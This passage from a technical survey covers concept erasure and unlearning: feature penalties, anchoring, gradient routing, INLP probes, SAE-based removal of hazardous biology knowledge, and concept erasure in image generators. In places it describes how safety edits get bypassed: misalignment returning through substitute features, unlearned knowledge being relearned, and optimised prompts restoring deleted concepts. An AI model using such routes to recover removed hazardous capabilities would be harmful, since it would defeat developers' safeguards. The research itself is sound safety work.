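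Two further experiments supported the third explanation. In the first, as the model wrote each word, the researchers replaced its representation at the penalised layer with the original model's. This eliminated the misalignment, so the signal must have passed through that layer despite the penalty. In the second, they repeated their search on the model in which misalignment had returned and found new features at that layer that could control the misalignment. Penalising the old and new features together kept misalignment lower during long training.

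A small example shows why substitution can take time. Suppose the training data rewards an output of 1, and the output is a + 0.1b, where a is the penalised feature and b is a weak substitute. Training minimises

(1 − a − 0.1b)² + 9a²

At first b is zero and a quickly settles at 0.1, so the output is only 0.1 and the penalty seems to have worked. But b is not penalized. It has little effect on the output, so its gradient is small and it grows slowly, until b = 10, a = 0 and the output is 1. The penalty delayed the behaviour and changed which feature produces it, but the training data still rewarded it. CAFT also fixes its directions in advance, so long training could get around it in the same way. CBDebug is less exposed to this problem because it changes the reward.

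### Reserving a place for a concept

All of these methods have to find a concept after training has determined how the model stores it. Sparse Concept Anchoring instead gives the concept a fixed place during the original training, so that an engineer knows what to delete later. Fraser and Wielopolski (2025), in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, tested it on a very small network that compresses a colour's red, green and blue values into four or five numbers and then reconstructs the colour.

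They reserved the first of these numbers for the concept "red". The network rescales each representation to length 1, and training adds a penalty for labelled examples of red:

1 − X·v, where v = (1, 0, 0, 0)

The penalty is zero when X points exactly along v. Another term pushes all representations apart. Only about 83 of 96,064 training samples had a "red" label, and the researchers deliberately made the labels unreliable. The training imposed no particular arrangement on the other colours.

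They then tried two kinds of deletion. Suppression projects out the red direction while the network runs. Weight ablation permanently zeroes the weights that write to and read from the first number. The table shows how much each increased the average squared error in a colour's three values, which range from 0 to 1.

| Colour | Anchored, suppression | Anchored, weight ablation | Isolated, suppression | Isolated, weight ablation |
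|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.34 |
| Cyan | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Lime | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Purple | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Answering mid-grey for red would give an error of 0.25, and answering with a random colour would give an average error of 0.33. Both deletions therefore left the network largely unable to reproduce red. But in the anchored network, weight ablation also destroyed the ability to reproduce cyan. Training had drawn red to the first number without keeping other colours away from it.

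The isolated network fixed this with extra penalties that pushed every colour away from the reserved number. The penalties were strong early in training, to keep that number free, and weakened later so that it could represent red. Weight ablation then removed red and left cyan intact. This method is similar to a side channel in reverse, since it reserves a unit for the concept to be removed instead of the information to be kept.

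The table shows the most selective network from a shortlist of the best of 60 training runs, and the results of weight ablation varied considerably across those runs. The errors measure only what the existing decoder could reconstruct, so a new decoder trained after the deletion might recover more. Fraser and Wielopolski point out that, before rescaling, red inputs may produce unusually short representations once their main component is gone, which could reveal that something was removed.

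The colour network also forces all its information through four or five numbers, whereas a language model has many layers, with connections that carry information past each of them. *Intervening on Sparse, Anchored Concepts*, a later summary of the work, calls language models the most pressing next step and lists these connections among the ways a model might bypass an anchored concept.

### Reserved places in language models

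The larger tests of reserved places use a different method, introduced by Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) in *Gradient Routing*. It controls which of the model's weights each training example can change, rather than shaping representations. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, used a version of it to remove biology from a language model with 254 million parameters, trained on Wikipedia. In each layer, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 neurons. Articles labelled as biology could update only the reserved weights. For some of the other articles, the researchers switched the reserved weights off so that the model learned to work without them. The remaining articles had no restrictions. After training, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero.

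Labels always miss some examples, but training seems to reduce the effect of these omissions. In a smaller experiment, Shilov and colleagues removed Spanish from a model trained on English and Spanish stories, leaving 20% of the Spanish text unlabelled. Those 144 million tokens could update any weight. After the deletion, the model performed about as well on Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. The weights reserved for Spanish already handled it, so the unlabelled text mostly changed those weights too. The share of this learning that went into other weights fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

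The deletion was also hard to reverse. The Wikipedia model needed 92 million tokens of further training on biology to catch up with a model that had never lost it. A model trained without biology or related subjects needed the same amount, while a model that had unlearned biology after training needed only 13 million. The deletion method slowed the learning of general knowledge by the equivalent of about 5% of the training compute.

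In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to models with up to 5 billion parameters and several removable subjects, including virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics. They added a small module to each layer for each subject. At every size they tested, removing a module gave results close to those of a separate model trained without that subject's data. Restoring the removed knowledge with a small amount of fine-tuning was also about as hard as teaching it to the separate model.

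Even after a perfect deletion of this kind, a model keeps what it can learn from the rest of its training data. In an experiment on children's stories, Roland and colleagues measured a model's skill at predicting stories on each topic by how far through training an ordinary model reached the same skill. A model trained without stories about deadlines matched an ordinary model 65% of the way through training, because other stories contain much of the same language. A model with the module for that topic removed matched an ordinary model at 61%.

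These experiments also remove subjects that people can label one document at a time. Gender, by contrast, appears in biographies of every occupation, often in the same sentences that describe a person's work. Sending whole biographies to a reserved module would also send it the information about occupations, so deleting the module would remove both.

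## What else is damaged when a concept is deleted?

The features that reveal a deleted concept often have other uses. A feature that helps to predict gender may also help to predict occupation, so removing more of the proxies for gender usually causes collateral damage by removing more information about occupation. An edit can also do damage without removing the concept if the method for finding the concept picks the wrong direction.

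### When a probe learns the wrong direction

Iterative null-space projection (INLP) trains probes to predict a concept, such as gender, and deletes the directions they use. This assumes that a gender probe uses only gender features. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that such a probe may also use task features, even when the concept's own features predict the concept perfectly, so INLP may delete task features too.

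The reason is that training a linear probe tends to maximise its margin, the distance between its boundary and the nearest example. Suppose a representation has two numbers, a task feature and a concept feature, and there are four kinds of example:

| Task label | Concept | Original (task, concept) | After one projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Present | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| No | Absent | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) |
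| No | Present | (−1, 3) | (−2, 2) |
| Yes | Absent | (1, −3) | (2, −2) |

The sign of the second number always gives the concept. A probe that uses this number alone is right every time, with a margin of 1. A probe that adds the two numbers is also right every time but has a larger margin, 1.41, so training produces this probe. The task feature widens the margin because it agrees with the concept in the first two rows, which are the examples closest to the boundary.

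INLP then projects out the direction (1, 1). A task classifier that reads only the first number was always right before, but that number is now 0 in the first two rows, where the classifier can do no better than chance. The first number is now half the difference between the original task and concept features, so the classifier depends on the concept, which it didn't before. A new probe would still find the concept in the last two rows. A second round would project out the only remaining direction and set every representation to zero.

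To test this on real text, Kumar and colleagues needed classifiers that did not use the concept, so they trained each one only on examples with the same value of the concept. Deleting the concept should then make no difference. In one task, the classifier judged whether one sentence contradicts another, and the concept was the presence of words such as "no" and "never". After INLP, the classifier did no better than guessing at every level of correlation between the task and the concept except zero. On two sets of tweets, with the author's gender or race as the concept, accuracy fell below 60% whenever the task and the concept were correlated.

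Stopping INLP early did not solve the problem. In a test on artificial sentences, the task was to detect number words and the concept to delete was sentence length, which the researchers could change directly. When the two labels matched for 80% of the sentences, accuracy began to drop after several rounds of INLP. By then, changing the length shifted the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before the edit.

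Kumar and colleagues found similar failures in adversarial training, which trains a model to do its task and to keep a probe from detecting the concept. On the contradiction task, it reduced the model's reliance on negation words without eliminating it, and it caused a classifier that had not relied on those words to start relying on them.

The main INLP experiments kept the task classifier fixed, so retraining it might recover information that had only moved to another direction. Training each probe on examples with the same task label would also remove the misleading correlation with that label. Ravfogel and colleagues did something similar in their fairness experiments by using one occupation at a time.

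### Does a drop in accuracy show that the model used the concept?

In amnesic probing, Elazar and colleagues deleted a property from BERT with INLP and took a drop in word-prediction accuracy as evidence that the model had used it. Kumar and colleagues built classifiers that did not use the concept being deleted, but deleting it still lowered their accuracy. Amnesic probing would therefore have wrongly suggested that the classifiers used the concept.

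Elazar and colleagues used a second control besides deleting random directions. They supplied the true value of the deleted property as an extra input and retrained the layer that predicts words. If accuracy recovers, the missing property may explain the drop.

Dobrzeniecka and colleagues repeated both controls with INLP, LEACE and mean projection, which removes the differences between class averages. The unedited model predicted 94.1% of words correctly.

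| Deleted property | Eraser | Directions removed | Accuracy after deletion | Accuracy after random deletion | Accuracy with labels supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed parts of speech | INLP | 765 | 14.6% | 4.9% | 92.2% |
| Detailed parts of speech | Mean projection | 45 | 65.4% | 93.9% | 96.8% |
| Detailed parts of speech | LEACE | 45 | 71.0% | 94.0% | 96.8% |
| Coarse parts of speech | INLP | 240 | 73.0% | 90.2% | 96.6% |
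| Coarse parts of speech | Mean projection | 12 | 86.9% | 94.1% | 96.8% |
| Coarse parts of speech | LEACE | 12 | 90.2% | 94.0% | 96.8% |

For detailed parts of speech, random deletion did more damage than INLP, so INLP failed that control. The other two erasers passed it. BERT therefore probably uses this information, but the drop varies with the eraser, from 23 points with LEACE to 80 with INLP.

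The gentler erasers also lowered accuracy on fewer kinds of words. When mean projection removed coarse parts of speech, accuracy on determiners such as "the" fell by 68 points, while accuracy on verbs and prepositions did not change. INLP lowered accuracy on verbs by 10 points and on prepositions by 22.

The control that supplies labels is easier to pass than it seems, because the labels give the model information it didn't have before. Accuracy with the labels was often higher than in the unedited model, and Elazar and colleagues found that supplying them without deleting anything raised accuracy by 3 to 4 points. They acknowledge that a model could use the labels to make up for unrelated damage. Random deletion has a different weakness as a control, because random directions are unlikely to resemble task features correlated with the concept.

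Even with a better eraser, a drop in accuracy may not mean that the classifier used the concept. If the task is correlated with the concept, LEACE has to weaken the linear task signal or offset it, as it did on the chest X-rays. This happens whether or not the classifier uses the concept. Kumar and colleagues propose applying the eraser to a classifier known not to use the concept. If that classifier's accuracy also drops, a similar drop in the model under study is not evidence that it uses the concept.

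### Removing hazardous biology from language models

Deleting sparse autoencoder (SAE) features might be more precise than deleting the directions a probe finds. Much of the evidence comes from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions about potentially dangerous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Each question has four options, so guessing scores about 25%.

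In an early study, *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) edited the SAE features of two small Gemma models without changing the models' weights. One feature responded to text about natural selection, mutation and adaptation. Setting it to zero had no noticeable effect on a question about antibiotic resistance in bats, and the model still gave the right answer with more than 99% probability. The model switched firmly to a wrong answer only when the researchers forced the feature to about −20. The feature's highest normal activity was about 11.

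The researchers also tried pushing the representation along the directions of random features, while still using the original features to decide when to edit. This removed much less of the hazardous knowledge in Gemma-2-2B. In the older Gemma model, it worked as well as the original edit, so that edit may have worked by disrupting the model in general.

Farrell and colleagues also compared their method with Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which trains the model's weights to give hazardous text a meaningless representation while leaving representations of ordinary text alone. At similar levels of forgetting, the SAE edits did more damage to answers about history, geography, computer science and ageing, but seemed to interfere less with predicting ordinary text. RMU also made one model answer "A" to 62% of questions, up from 25%, so a low score on WMDP doesn't necessarily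 mean that the knowledge is gone.

A later method, which Ashuach, Arad and colleagues (2025) introduced in *CRISP*, uses SAE features to choose what to change and then changes the weights:

1. Find the features that are active much more often, and much more strongly, in hazardous virology abstracts than in general biology abstracts.
2. Fine-tune the model to reduce these features' activity on the hazardous abstracts, with penalties for changing its representations of general biology or of a few extra sentences about the subject.

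The table compares CRISP with RMU and ELM, another method that changes the weights. The biology questions are at school and college level. MMLU is the exam covering many academic subjects. A language model rated fluency from 0 to 2 on texts about related topics such as genetics and infection.

| Model | Method | Hazardous biology | Ordinary biology | MMLU | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 68.3% | 76.8% | 61.2% | 1.24 |
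| Llama-3.1-8B | ELM | 41.4% | 62.2% | 55.3% | 0.25 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | RMU | 34.5% | 67.8% | 59.5% | 0.56 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | CRISP | 30.9% | 74.1% | 60.3% | 0.77 |
| Gemma-2-2B | None | 55.3% | 55.3% | 46.3% | 1.07 |
| Gemma-2-2B | ELM | 27.8% | 40.5% | 35.8% | 0.14 |
| Gemma-2-2B | RMU | 27.8% | 48.8% | 42.8% | 0.76 |
| Gemma-2-2B | CRISP | 29.7% | 54.5% | 46.3% | 0.92 |

RMU lowered Llama's MMLU score by less than 2 points but lowered its score on ordinary biology by 9. CRISP lowered the MMLU score by 1 point and the biology score by 3, and it removed more of the hazardous knowledge. CRISP mainly damaged Llama's writing, lowering its fluency from 1.24 to 0.77. CRISP's lead over the other methods was smaller on cybersecurity questions.

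Some of the features that CRISP selected in Gemma also seemed to combine several concepts. An online database of SAE features described one as being about flowers and another about financial crises, but the first was also active on text about viral replication, and the second on text about poisoning and terrorism. Suppressing either feature could affect all the topics it responds to. Ashuach and colleagues caution that some hazardous knowledge may survive, and that it is not yet known how well CRISP resists deliberate attempts to extract it.

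Making deletion harder to reverse may increase the damage. *SAUL* (2026) compared four unlearning methods on the language model Zephyr-7B, each tuned to bring the average score on hazardous biology and cybersecurity close to 25%. Three left MMLU scores between 53.5% and 54.2%. The fourth, which aims to prevent the model from relearning the material, left a score of 41.4%. The methods differ in several ways, so resistance to relearning may not explain the whole gap.

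### Erasing objects and styles from image generators

Text-to-image diffusion models turn random noise into a picture over many steps, guided by a written prompt. Developers may want to stop such a model from drawing nudity or copying an artist's style. Researchers often test deletion on UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark with 20 objects and 50 styles. They use image classifiers to check whether the deleted concept is missing and the others are still recognisable.

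Some earlier methods did severe damage. UCE, which edits the model's weights, removed the target object from 94.3% of images, but the classifiers then recognised the intended object in only 39.4% of images of other objects, and the intended style in only 34.7%.

Cywiński and Deja (2025) instead used an SAE in *SAeUron*. They trained it on the diffusion model's representations from many steps of the drawing process. To find the features for a concept, they gave each feature a score:

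score = share of all feature activity with the concept − share without it

A feature that accounts for 6% of the activity in pictures of dogs and 1% in other pictures scores 0.05. A feature that accounts for 10% in both kinds of picture scores zero, however active it is. SAeUron selects the highest-scoring features, about two per object on average.

While the model generates an image, SAeUron checks whether the activity h of each selected feature is above its usual level. If it is, the method replaces h with γμh, where μ is the feature's average activity in images of the concept and γ is a negative number. For example, with γ = −1, μ = 2 and h = 3, the new activity is −6. SAeUron leaves the reconstruction error in place, as the usual SAE edit does.

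Suppressing a concept's features works best if different concepts have different features. But sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are trained only to reconstruct a model's activations accurately using few features at a time, so concepts may share features. For example, a feature for bold outlines might score highly for "dogs in cartoon style" because such outlines are rare in the other pictures. Suppressing it would also damage pictures of flowers in cartoon style.

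Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning*, tried to prevent this sharing with a method called SAEParate. It adds a term to the SAE's training objective for each pair of pictures, i and j, that show the same concept:

−log [exp(uᵢ·uⱼ / τ) / Σₖ exp(uᵢ·uₖ / τ)]

Here uᵢ is the list of feature activities for picture i, rescaled to length 1. The sum covers all the other pictures in the training batch, and τ controls how sharply the term separates similar from dissimilar pictures. The term is small when pictures of the same concept activate similar features and pictures of different concepts activate different ones. When the target is a combination such as "dogs in cartoon style", pictures that match only the object or only the style count four times as much in the sum. SAEParate also weights the parts of a picture that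 correspond to the concept's words in the prompt more heavily, and adds a layer to the SAE's encoder.

The next table shows results for deleting one combination of object and style. ESD and SalUn are earlier methods that retrain the diffusion model. The last three columns give the share of other pictures that remained recognisable.

| Method | Combination removed | Same style, other objects | Same object, other styles | Unrelated pictures |
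|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 91.4% | 4.9% | 14.7% | 84.4% |
| SalUn | 42.2% | 62.5% | 70.9% | 87.3% |
| SAeUron | 63.0% | 17.0% | 75.8% | 71.9% |
| SAEParate | 94.1% | 93.5% | 91.7% | 98.8% |

The improvement was smaller for deleting a whole object. SAEParate raised the removal rate from SAeUron's 78.8% to 95.2% and left recognition of other objects and styles about the same. When the researchers deleted five objects one after another, average recognition of the concepts that should have remained fell from 97.9% to 5.0% with SAeUron, and from 97.1% to 87.7% with SAEParate.

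SAEParate also has drawbacks. Training needs labels for at least the concept to be deleted and the group to be kept. In a smaller experiment, the share of variance left in the reconstruction error rose from 17% to 22%, so the edit could reach less of the representation. Prompts optimised to bring the deleted object back cut SAEParate's removal rate from 94.9% to 49.7%, though SAeUron's fell further, to 34.2%. In a preliminary test on Stable Diffusion 3.5, a model with a different design, SAEParate removed objects more often than SAeUron (71.7% against 43.3%) but preserved others less well (60.3% against 70.8%).

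### Choosing what to test afterwards

How much damage a researcher finds from ESD depends heavily on which pictures they test. ESD left 84.4% of unrelated pictures intact but made nearly all pictures of other objects in the same style unrecognisable.

Studies of language models often check for side effects on material far from the deleted concept. *ICCU* (2026), *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (2026) and *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) all use MMLU, which covers 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. The method in the third paper lowered Zephyr-7B's score on hazardous cybersecurity from 43.1% to 26.5%, but its MMLU score only from 58.9% to 58.1%. If all MMLU subjects counted equally, an edit that lowered accuracy by 30 points in each of two subjects related to the deleted concept would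 lower the overall score by about 1 point.

| Study | Deleted | Tested afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Farrell and colleagues | Hazardous biology | History, geography, computer science and ageing |
| *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* | Hazardous cybersecurity | All of MMLU |
| Ashuach and colleagues | Hazardous biology | School and college biology, all of MMLU, fluency |
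| Kim and colleagues | Dogs in cartoon style | Other cartoons, other pictures of dogs, unrelated pictures |
| Kim and colleagues | Golden Retrievers | 13 other breeds of dog |

Preserving other dog breeds was difficult for both SAE methods. SAeUron removed Golden Retrievers from 75.0% of pictures but left only 33.1% of the other breeds recognisable. SAEParate removed them from every picture and left 77.2% of the other breeds recognisable. TRUST, a method that retrains selected weights, also removed them from every picture and left 68.8% recognisable.

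The material methods try to protect during training varies in the same way. CRISP uses general biology abstracts. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) uses Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and the multi-turn study uses Wikidata, a database of general facts. Part of CRISP's advantage on ordinary biology over less specialised methods could come from its choice of text. That choice probably doesn't explain its lead over RMU and ELM, which also try to preserve the model's representations of the retained text.

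### Edits that do little damage

Some edits seem narrow. CRISP reduced Gemma's score on hazardous knowledge almost to the level of guessing while keeping its score on ordinary biology within 1 point of the original. Suppressing the French feature in Gemma 3 left its MMLU score intact, although the model could still understand French. MANCE brought probe accuracy close to guessing in most of its tests while lowering accuracy on a control concept by at most 3 points.

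*ESSI* (Baker, 2026) reports particularly small side effects in image generation. Baker deleted each of the 20 UnlearnCanvas objects from SDXL-Turbo, a fast image generator, and redrew 950 pictures of the other 19 from the same starting noise. With SAeUron's features and a tuned edit strength, the target disappeared from 93.7% of its pictures. The classifiers still recognised 98.3% of the other objects and 96.9% of the styles.

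Baker's own method outlines the object in each picture and ranks features only by their activity inside the outline, so shared backgrounds don't affect the choice. It removed the target less often, from 82.7% of pictures, but preserved 99.5% of the other objects and 98.5% of the styles. It also needed about 9,000 times less computation than SAeUron to choose the features.

These edits lowered the average over 19 objects by less than 2 points. Losing one object completely would have lowered it by about 5, so the typical deletion did not destroy even the most similar object on the list. The average could still hide partial damage to a close relative, such as cats after the deletion of dogs. The test also cannot detect damage within a category, such as the loss of other breeds when Golden Retrievers are deleted.
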